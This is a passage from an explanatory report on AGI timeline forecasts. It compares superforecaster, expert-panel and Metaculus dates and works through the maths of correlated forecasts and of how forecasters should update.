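Forecasts of AI's wider effects show a different pattern. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, but AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves, followed by agents, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Forecasters can extrapolate the fairly smooth trends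 in computing power and test scores, but they have no equivalent trend for politics.

### What the misses imply for AGI dates

When AI systems reach a benchmark earlier than expected, the expected wait for AGI gets shorter only if it included time for developing the skill the benchmark measures. Suppose that in 2025 someone expected AGI in 15 years, with five years for expert-level reasoning and then ten for reliability, long projects and physical work, but the reasoning took only one year. The total wait would be 11 years if the rest still took ten, but three if the rest also went five times as fast. A FrontierMath score isn't enough to tell which of these will happen.

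Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey supports this caution. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Some people also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, whereas Lifland's median was about 2031. They disagree about how well benchmarks measure the ability to do real work, so high scores alone won't resolve their disagreement.

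The misses count much more heavily against people who forecast late dates because they believed current methods would stall. Several XPT teams made that argument, and it has failed badly on mathematics and coding. It could still prove right about robotics or work that takes months.

Gains in AI capabilities don't count against forecasters who define AGI by its economic effects and expected little change by 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models are becoming impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predicted, but useful at the rate that people with long timelines predicted. Revenue is the best evidence against his claim about usefulness, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

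Forecasters have started to raise their expectations of AI. In LEAP surveys in mid-2025 and spring 2026, participants forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters, who were more cautious than experts in 2022, also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

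### The XPT questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several bear on AGI or on its economic effects:

| Question | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Has Nick Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists? | A "yes" would strongly favour the experts, but a "no" would hardly favour the superforecasters |
| Has an "advanced AI" passed the tournament's four tests? | A pass would mean that both groups' median dates, 2046 and 2060, were far too late |
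| What share of people in OECD countries are in the labour force? | A sharp fall could mean that AI was replacing workers, though ageing and recessions also lower it |
| What share of US GDP comes from software and information services? | A large rise would suggest that better models had become a bigger part of the economy |
| How much does the US spend on computer research and development? | A surprise here would help explain why AI had moved faster or slower than expected |

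Both groups thought a "yes" on the Bostrom question was unlikely, so a "yes" would be much stronger evidence about whose forecast was better than a "no" would. The superforecasters gave "yes" a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99 to 91). With the larger expert group's forecast of 3%, a "yes" would favour the experts by only three to one.

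Other questions cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. These will test whether climate experts are still too optimistic about their own technologies. The organisers also plan to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, since they learned almost nothing from accuracy over three years.

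## What dates do superforecaster teams and expert panels give?

Organised groups of forecasters have mostly given later dates for AGI than Metaculus users. In spring 2026, the median date was 2050 among the LEAP panel's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, compared with about 2032 for the general AI question on Metaculus. The LEAP medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century and would be several years later without that condition. In January 2023, a small team called Samotsvety gave a date of about 2041.

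### Samotsvety's forecasts

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety to compete as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They later invited people with strong records there and on other sites, mainly Good Judgment Open. A few members are superforecasters, and about five had some expertise in AI.

In September 2022, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Within a few months of that forecast, the XPT's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 in a follow-up survey. Both groups had good forecasting records and used nearly the same definition of AGI, based on cheap AI replacing human workers.

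Samotsvety's members also disagreed among themselves, with estimates for the next 20 years ranging from 10% to 70%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest. He also calculated a separate result for the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, since many people in that movement worry about AI. Their combined forecast was 26% within 20 years and 77% by 2100. The movement's influence therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the group's forecast, although five people are too few to be sure.

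Lifland trusted these numbers more than those of superforecasters in general, though he admitted he was biased. He gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its forecasters on those questions had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. Most Samotsvety members had discussed such a report section by section over several weeks.

Epoch AI then asked for an update, and eight members made new forecasts in January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI this time as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test. The AI would compete against people in the top 5% of the population for general knowledge, who could consult experts. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of these people.

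| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| **Average** | **31%** | **63%** | **81%** | **2041** |

Six of the eight medians fall between 2034 and 2039. The other two raise the average to 2041, while the median of all eight is 2038.

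F1 and F6 gave the highest chances of AGI by 2030, but were the only members whose forecasts never reached a 90% chance at any date. Both thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would never come, because a catastrophe might end or cripple civilisation first. Samotsvety's average date for a 90% chance, 2164, excludes these two, so it is too early to represent the whole group. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

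How the forecasts are combined matters much more for the distant future than for the median. In a comment on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), David Atkinson fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each member's answers before combining them. The median hardly changed, moving to 2043, and the chance of AGI by 2030 came out at 28%, which some summaries quote instead of 31%. But the date for a 90% chance moved 60 years earlier, to 2104. A gamma distribution assumes that AGI arrives eventually, so Atkinson's method can't represent the view that it may never come.

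In 2022, Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Four months later, its average member gave about 50%, a large increase, though the group described the earlier forecasts as "a bit lower". Members said they had spent more time on the question, thought through AI progress year by year and used the latest systems. But they had also switched from a definition of AGI based on replacing all human labour to one based on conversation, which should make the forecast date earlier even if nobody's expectations had changed.

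Another commenter objected that a Turing test was an odd target, because judges might still unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and an AI that passed might be too expensive to have much economic effect. Yagudin replied that members had been told to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore awkward edge cases. That probably made their answers more useful as opinions about AGI, but readers can't be sure what each of the eight people was forecasting, and nobody can score the answers strictly.

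Samotsvety's strong record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, so it has the same limitation as the superforecasters' record. Lifland now makes forecasts with the AI Futures Project. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Lifland had moved his median date for AI good enough to replace a leading lab's software engineers earlier by about a year and a half.

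### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, asked its superforecasters about AGI at around the same time, as part of a project that was mainly a review of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seize power. The superforecasters first wrote reviews and forecasts alone in 2022, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

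In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023), superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. But they gave an 80% chance that by then it would be possible and affordable to build APS systems, Carlsmith's term for highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand how having power would help them. Carlsmith's own estimate was 65%.

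The two answers can both be right, because the definitions differ and because people might be able to build a system but choose not to. Carlsmith doubts that these differences justify a gap as large as 40 percentage points. His definition was also ambiguous, and one superforecaster gave a separate forecast for each of two possible meanings of "strategic awareness".

The 40% figure is also about three times the 13% from the XPT's follow-up survey. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the survey and Good Judgment's final round, and Good Judgment's forecasters could discuss their answers, unlike the survey's respondents. Either could explain part of the difference. People who quote "the superforecaster forecast" for AGI in this period could mean very different numbers.

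### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to survey the same people every month for three years. This lets the institute track how individuals change their minds, which a Metaculus median can't show.

The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives the make-up of the expert panel:

| Field | Experts | Background |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 | Think tanks and research groups such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI |
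| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 professors |

LEAP's panel is much larger and more varied than the XPT's group of AI experts. Most of its participants from the general public had been unusually engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

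In the first three surveys, the institute found no clear differences between the four fields, including between AI company staff and economists. It compared every pair of fields on each relevant question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly with others in their own field. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

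### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Early in LEAP, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported, incorrectly, that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and that version of the result became well known.

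Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the survey had not asked for that chance. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match, so the answer is a predicted share of a vote. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is very different from a 55% chance of winning the election.

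A forecaster's best guess at the vote share depends on three things: the chance of rapid progress, the share of the panel that would recognise it, and the share that would choose "rapid" even if progress had been slower. Suppose one panelist puts the chance at 10% and expects those shares to be 80% and 15%. The predicted vote for "rapid" is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

Now suppose another panelist puts the chance at 30% and expects shares of 60% and 5%:

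0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 21.5%

The two experts give the same answer, although one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. So we can't convert an average answer of 23% into the experts' own probability without knowing what they think of their colleagues.

The blogger titotal, who had worked through the mathematics, raised the criticism with the institute. In November 2025 the institute corrected the paper and its forum post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that a forecast of the vote can be scored objectively, unlike a prediction that progress will be "rapid". They also argued that asking panelists to forecast the vote stops a stubborn panelist from simply repeating their own opinion.

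The corrected sentence is accurate only if the panelists understood the question. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. The 23% probably mixes predicted vote shares with personal probabilities. titotal suggested asking for the two separately.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, so the choices could push people toward expecting fast progress. This objection now looks weak for software, because the slow scenario had AI handling half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and by July 2026 AI systems could complete week-long programming tasks. The objection is still reasonable for the parts about household robots.

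Good Judgment has criticised another LEAP summary, from February 2026, in which the institute described superforecasters as bullish about when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report was much more qualified. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI.

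### A separate panel on progress by 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and several economists gave similar scenarios to a different panel. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and less senior than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups.

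This survey asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI's abilities in 2030, and the answers had to add up to 100%. In the rapid scenario, which was close to some definitions of AGI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

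Superforecasters were the most sceptical group, and they agreed with each other the most. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 15% chance. Superforecasters gave slow progress a 45% chance, while economists gave it 38.6%.

### LEAP's AGI dates

LEAP asked about AGI directly in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

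- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so it won't rise if workers later become better with the help of AI.
- It costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. If a professional costs $60 an hour, the AI can cost up to $300 for the same work.

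A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines the target differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of human performance to beat but is looser about the range of work. People may therefore quote the same dates with either definition.

Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. They also estimated the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% for both groups, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

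Those years leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement this century. Multiplying the experts' dates by their 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On this calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' overall median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate because the medians come from separate answers and may not describe any one person's views.

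The institute's summary gives 2050 in a heading as the experts' median date for AGI. The heading omits the assumption that AGI arrives this century and the panel's role in deciding when it has arrived, although the text below explains both. Unlike the 2030 scenario question, the new question asks for a real probability. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. A panelist who expects excitement to lead the panel to recognize AGI too early should give a date earlier than their own.

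LEAP is due to end in 2028, so it is also unclear who would vote in 2050. Future panelists might use AI every day and hold it to a higher standard, or they might all be people who joined the field because they believed in AGI. Today's panelists have to forecast both the technology and how such a group would judge it.

LEAP's definition of AGI probably accounts for much of the almost two-decade gap between its dates and Metaculus's. The definition has no robotics test, which should make LEAP's dates earlier. But it covers every office job, so one occupation where AI lags can delay the date. The general AI question on Metaculus tests intellectual ability mostly through exams and short programming problems.

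Economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, which looks high beside a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The forecasts come from different panels, but the requirements for rapid progress are also much easier to meet. The rapid scenario only has to match reality better than two alternatives do, while LEAP's AGI has to succeed in every occupation.

### Have superforecasters overtaken the experts?

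In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP they expected AGI three years earlier. The two surveys differ in almost every other respect:

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 2060 | 2047 |
| Experts' median | 2046 | 2050 |
| Target | An AI passes four tests | Most panelists agree that AI beats strong professionals at all non-physical work |
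| Does the date assume arrival before 2100? | No | Yes |
| Who the experts were | Specialists in AI and several existential risks | Computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy staff |

The XPT median that Hadshar reports came from a small, different group of people, and LEAP's experts were forecasting a harder target, so the experts' later date doesn't show that experts became more sceptical.

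For superforecasters, a real change of view is more likely. In 2026 they gave an earlier date, even though LEAP's target is harder than passing exams, a Turing test and a video game. However, the 2047 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If their answers were spread like the experts', their overall median would be in the mid-2050s, only about five years earlier than the XPT's 2060. The shift can't be measured precisely because the wording changed.

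Other surveys suggest when the order may have changed. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, superforecasters' and experts' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts. When they differed, superforecasters predicted less progress 86% of the time. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8% for superforecasters. Drug discovery was the exception. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. Karger and colleagues still found superforecasters the most sceptical group that winter.

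If superforecasters did overtake experts, it therefore happened around the spring of 2026, and only on some questions. A three-year gap is also small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since the middle half of their forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. There is better evidence that the large gap of 2022 had mostly closed among the people LEAP surveyed. They may all still be too cautious, because AI soon exceeded many of LEAP's near-term forecasts, and the AGI survey closed four months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

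### Revised views of AI's impact

LEAP had asked about AGI in these terms only once, so its results can't show how individual members changed their dates. It did ask its question about AI's impact on society by 2040 a second time, nine months later. That question uses the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans is at level 10.

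Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. They still expected slightly less impact by 2040 than experts did, even though they gave an earlier date for AGI. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the likeliest level of impact. By 2026, they most often chose level 8, which is comparable to the impact of electricity, and 43% of them picked it. The share of experts choosing level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

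About 74% of respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The average therefore does not show that a fair number of people became much less impressed by AI during nine months of rapid progress. Some of them may have read the scale differently the second time, since its levels are broad and it is hard to measure the difference between electricity and agriculture.

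### Forecasting a deliberate delay

In late 2026, the Swift Centre asked a panel of experienced forecasters how much people might deliberately delay AI that can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance of government rules or voluntary restraint by companies delaying it by a year or more.

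The panel split into two camps on whether US government rules would cause a delay of at least a month. Four forecasters put the chance at 25% to 30% and four at 55% to 70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect advanced AI soonest, which leaves governments less time to act. The panel also disagreed about how long a pause could last, partly because members differed on how quickly China would catch up if only the United States slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%.

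The AI Futures Project's timelines assume no more deliberate slowing than in the recent past. When Oscar added the panel's delays to them, the median dates moved seven to nine months later. The same adjustment would be wrong for LEAP because its members gave their overall expectations. Their dates should already include any chance they saw of governments or companies slowing AI down.

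## Are the forecasts independent evidence or one community's opinion repeated?

The forecasts are much less independent than the number of forecasters suggests. One person can forecast on Metaculus, trade on Manifold and belong to a forecasting team, and many of these people read the same few writers. But copying is a poor explanation for why groups with different members have also come to expect faster AI progress. The trend toward earlier dates also doesn't prove that anyone revised their forecasts badly.

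In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a date for AGI have worked one out themselves. They may treat each other's dates as new evidence when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

Treating forecasts that share a source as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone gives an event a 50% chance, then learns that three people each put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. A commenter on Clarke's post recommends multiplying the odds, which gives 27 to 1, or 96%. That is reasonable if the three had separate evidence, but if they all got their odds from the same writer, the answer should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

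A copied forecast can still be right. Another commenter recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. Almost none could give a reason except that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced the claim to a single source, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

### Who forecasts on AI questions

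Nobody appears to have published data on how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question also trade on Manifold, belong to a forecasting team or read LessWrong. Metaculus surveyed its users in 2023, for the first time in nearly three years. Christian Williams, in *ChristianWilliams's Shortform*, invited readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, to take part. The first takeaways Metaculus published were about site features, such as conditional questions.

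People already interested in AI risk are probably overrepresented on Metaculus, though the site's links to them don't show by how much. Metaculus' *FAQ* lists artificial intelligence and effective altruism among the site's main subjects. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Metaculus also hosts a yearly forecasting contest, with a $10,000 prize pool in 2026, for Scott Alexander's blog, which is popular with LessWrong users.

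*Survey Results Pt. 4* reports answers from about 150 Manifold users who volunteered for a survey by plasmabloggin. One question was Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment about whether to take one box or two when a near-perfect predictor has already filled them. Professional philosophers slightly favour taking both boxes, while LessWrong users tend to favour one. On Manifold, 129 people chose one box and 13 chose two. Nine respondents expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them after death, and eight expected heaven or hell. plasmabloggin attributes such answers to the rationalist movement, the community around LessWrong. That seems right, although the volunteers may have been the users most involved in that community.

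Some users reject this description. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* denies that Manifold represents "collective EA or rationalist consciousness". Its writer ranks fairly well on both Manifold and Metaculus, an example of the overlap between the two sites.

Real-money markets probably attract a different crowd, since so much of their trading is on sports. In Pew Research Center's analysis of 11,989 Polymarket accounts between 7 May and 19 June 2026, the typical account made 46 trades on 10 different days, with an average value of $6.50. Trading records don't show what people read or whether they also forecast on Metaculus. Polymarket's AGI price may still be fairly independent of the other forecasts, but it predicts an OpenAI announcement, and very few people trade on it.

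The XPT has the clearest figures on community membership. About 42% of its domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he would have preferred to sample experts from a defined list of 2,000 people, so readers would know whom the sample represented.

The same names also recur across projects. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Samotsvety's Eli Lifland, suggested a survey about whose timelines people trust, and he was one of the people respondents named most often. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's timeline forecasts, gave feedback on that survey's results. Open Philanthropy has funded both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk. None of this is improper, and some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but the same view found in five places may come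 from fewer than five groups.

### Whom forecasters listen to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the three sources they relied on most for AI timelines. The most common answers were their own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke and McCaffary also counted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one cluster because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

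Anyone could answer the survey, and it had no question about who forecast on Metaculus. It may also overstate independence, because people like to say they think for themselves. Clarke suspected that some of the less common sources relied on Cotra or others near the top. In the XPT, participants with short timelines cited both Cotra and Metaculus. If some Metaculus forecasters had also relied on Cotra, those participants were partly counting the same opinion twice.

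Forecasters can make the same error without copying each other's numbers. One commenter on Clarke's first post argued that technical evidence is often "disguised testimonial evidence", because the arguments a person hears come from people who already found them convincing. Clarke replied that adopting an argument after judging it for yourself isn't deference. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the forecasts independent. A hundred people who carefully judge the same argument can all make the same mistake if nobody shows them the best objection.

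Members of a community can also ignore the same evidence. One commenter said the community dismisses critics such as Gary Marcus and whole fields, including cognitive science and the history of technology. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, talked to about two dozen others in the field at an effective altruism conference in 2025. Several newcomers among them had apparently never considered that the current type of large model might not lead to AGI.

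Some forecasters try to limit the problem. One contributor to the discussion of *Broad Timelines* usually gives probabilities close to their own view, before adjusting for what others think, "to avoid deference cascades". Their adjusted forecast is a little wider and has a later median, but they admit that the two forecasts are hard to separate because their own view came from talking to many people.

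### Herding on Metaculus

On yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year, the spread of forecasts barely shrank as more people joined. The middle half of forecasts covered 22 percentage points when four people had answered and 21 when 32 had. If later forecasters had simply copied the community prediction, the spread should have shrunk more. Forecasters chose the exact current median unusually often, even after allowing for their tendency to pick multiples of five, so some of them probably copied it. But there is little sign that copying increased as the crowd grew.

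This is only modest reassurance about AGI forecasts. Users got feedback on those questions within months, whereas someone who copies the AGI median may wait decades to find out if it was wrong. The comparison also can't detect people who copied their forecasts from the same article before visiting the site.

Thinking about other people's forecasts can even improve accuracy. Karger described an experiment that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One simply gave forecasts, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. Someone who defers to good forecasters may therefore improve their own forecast while adding almost no new information to the crowd's forecast.

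### What correlation costs

Averaging helps because one person's error often cancels another's. Metaculus notes that this works only if "the whole group is not biased in the same way". Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For k forecasters with independent errors, the variance would be σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

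k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,800 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is:

1,800 ÷ (1 + 1,799 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,800 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

However many people join, their forecasts can't be worth more than 1 ÷ r independent ones, where r is the correlation between forecasters' errors. If a typical forecaster misses the date of AGI by ten years, the average of 1,800 independent forecasts would typically miss by about three months. With a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically miss by about five and a half years, and recruiting another 10,000 similar people would make almost no difference.

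Metaculus also weights new forecasts so much more heavily than old ones that 1,900 forecasts, even if they were completely independent, would carry about as much information as 170 with equal weights. The formula for correlated errors also applies to whole platforms. If two platforms' errors have a correlation of 0.8, consulting both provides about as much information as 1.1 independent platforms.

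Nobody has measured r for AGI dates, so 0.3 is only an illustration. We can't estimate r from how closely the forecasts agree, because forecasts that cluster around the truth look the same as forecasts that cluster around a shared mistake. Measuring it requires known outcomes, preferably on many similar questions.

Resolved AI questions suggest that the correlation between users' errors is far from zero. On 46 of them, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.198 at resolution. The retired "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records, scored a better 0.128. If users' errors had been independent, they would mostly have cancelled out, and better weighting would have made little difference. The sample is small, but the gap between the scores is large.

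Groups with different members can still make the same error. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all forecast FrontierMath scores that were much too low. Readers of AI Digest, who were closer to the community that worries about AI, did better, so in this case underestimation was most common outside that community.

### Does a trend in the dates prove bad updating?

A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. If they give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance today and expect to say 60% next year, they already have a reason to say 60%. This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, so it doesn't show that years of movement toward earlier dates must be irrational, though some critics conclude that it does.

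Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then about 13.5 years. If a year passes without AGI, the wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date has moved exactly one year later. The chance of arrival within 14 years was initially:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51.2%

After a year without AGI, 13 years remain, and the chance is:

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 48.7%

The forecaster could have predicted this small fall, but only for the case where AGI didn't arrive. There was also a 5% chance that it would arrive and the probability would jump to 100%. The average of the two cases is:

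0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 48.7% ≈ 51.2%

The probability therefore has no predictable drift, although the median date usually moves later.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* finds it suspicious that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was still predicting it in two to three years 20 months later. A forecaster who believes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year would also keep predicting the same wait, which partly answers the complaint. The complaint is stronger against Amodei because he expects AGI to come from visible, steady progress. If that progress is on schedule, the wait should get shorter.

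The Metaculus curve is more skewed toward late dates than it would be if general AI had the same chance of arriving each year. On a smooth curve through its October 2026 quartiles, a year without general AI would move the median about a year and a half later, even if no forecaster changed their mind about anything else.

A forecaster can also expect their median to move earlier without having made any mistake. Suppose they give a 45% chance to AGI in 2030 and a 55% chance to AGI in 2100, and will learn next year which is right. Their median today is 2100. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2100, and the probability-weighted average of the two is about 2068, more than 30 years earlier than today's median.

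### The falls of 2022 and 2023 and the rise of 2025

The general question's median moved from mid-2057 in early 2022 to October 2031 by July 2023. The passage of time can't explain this, because it should have pushed the date slightly later. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the change is equivalent to raising that chance from about 2% to 8%.

The passage of time also can't explain most of the rise in 2025. The median moved three and a half years later between February and mid-October, but it would have moved only eight months if the yearly chance of AGI had stayed constant.

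Tracking the chance of AGI by a fixed date is a better way to test for predictable updating. The table shows estimates of the chance of general AI before 2032, based on Metaculus medians and quartiles, with linear interpolation between them where necessary.

| Date of reading | Median date | Chance before 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2045 | About 25% |
| By July 2023 | October 2031 | About 50% |
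| December 2024 | January 2032 | 50% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | About 55% |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | About 42% |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | About 55% |

The drop in the median in 2022 and 2023 looks much less strange in terms of probability, which only doubled while the median moved 13 years. A perfectly rational 25% forecast can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 50% at some point. Half the forecasts that reach 50% should come true, so if more than half of all 25% forecasts reached 50%, the events would happen more than 25% of the time. A rise from 5% to 50% would be more suspicious, since it should happen at most one time in ten.

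Since mid-2023 the probability has moved up and down without a steady trend. The weak AGI question also shows why it is risky to assume a trend will continue. Forecasters raised its chance of resolving by 2026 from about 25% in April 2022 to about 50% by July 2023, but it was still open when 2026 began.

Even a predictable trend in the community prediction wouldn't prove that individual forecasters were irrational. If good news about AI arrives and every active user responds at once, while others return to the site over the following months, the published median will keep moving in the same direction because it combines new forecasts with old ones. An observer could predict those later moves. On short yes-or-no questions, though, the direction of one change in the community prediction didn't help predict the next.

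### Extrapolating the trend line

The best-known attempt to extrapolate the trend appeared in the LessWrong discussion of Leong's March 2023 post. One commenter drew a straight line through the general question's medians and found that the median would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. The commenter had first obtained a date in June 2025, but got one four months later after downloading the data again.

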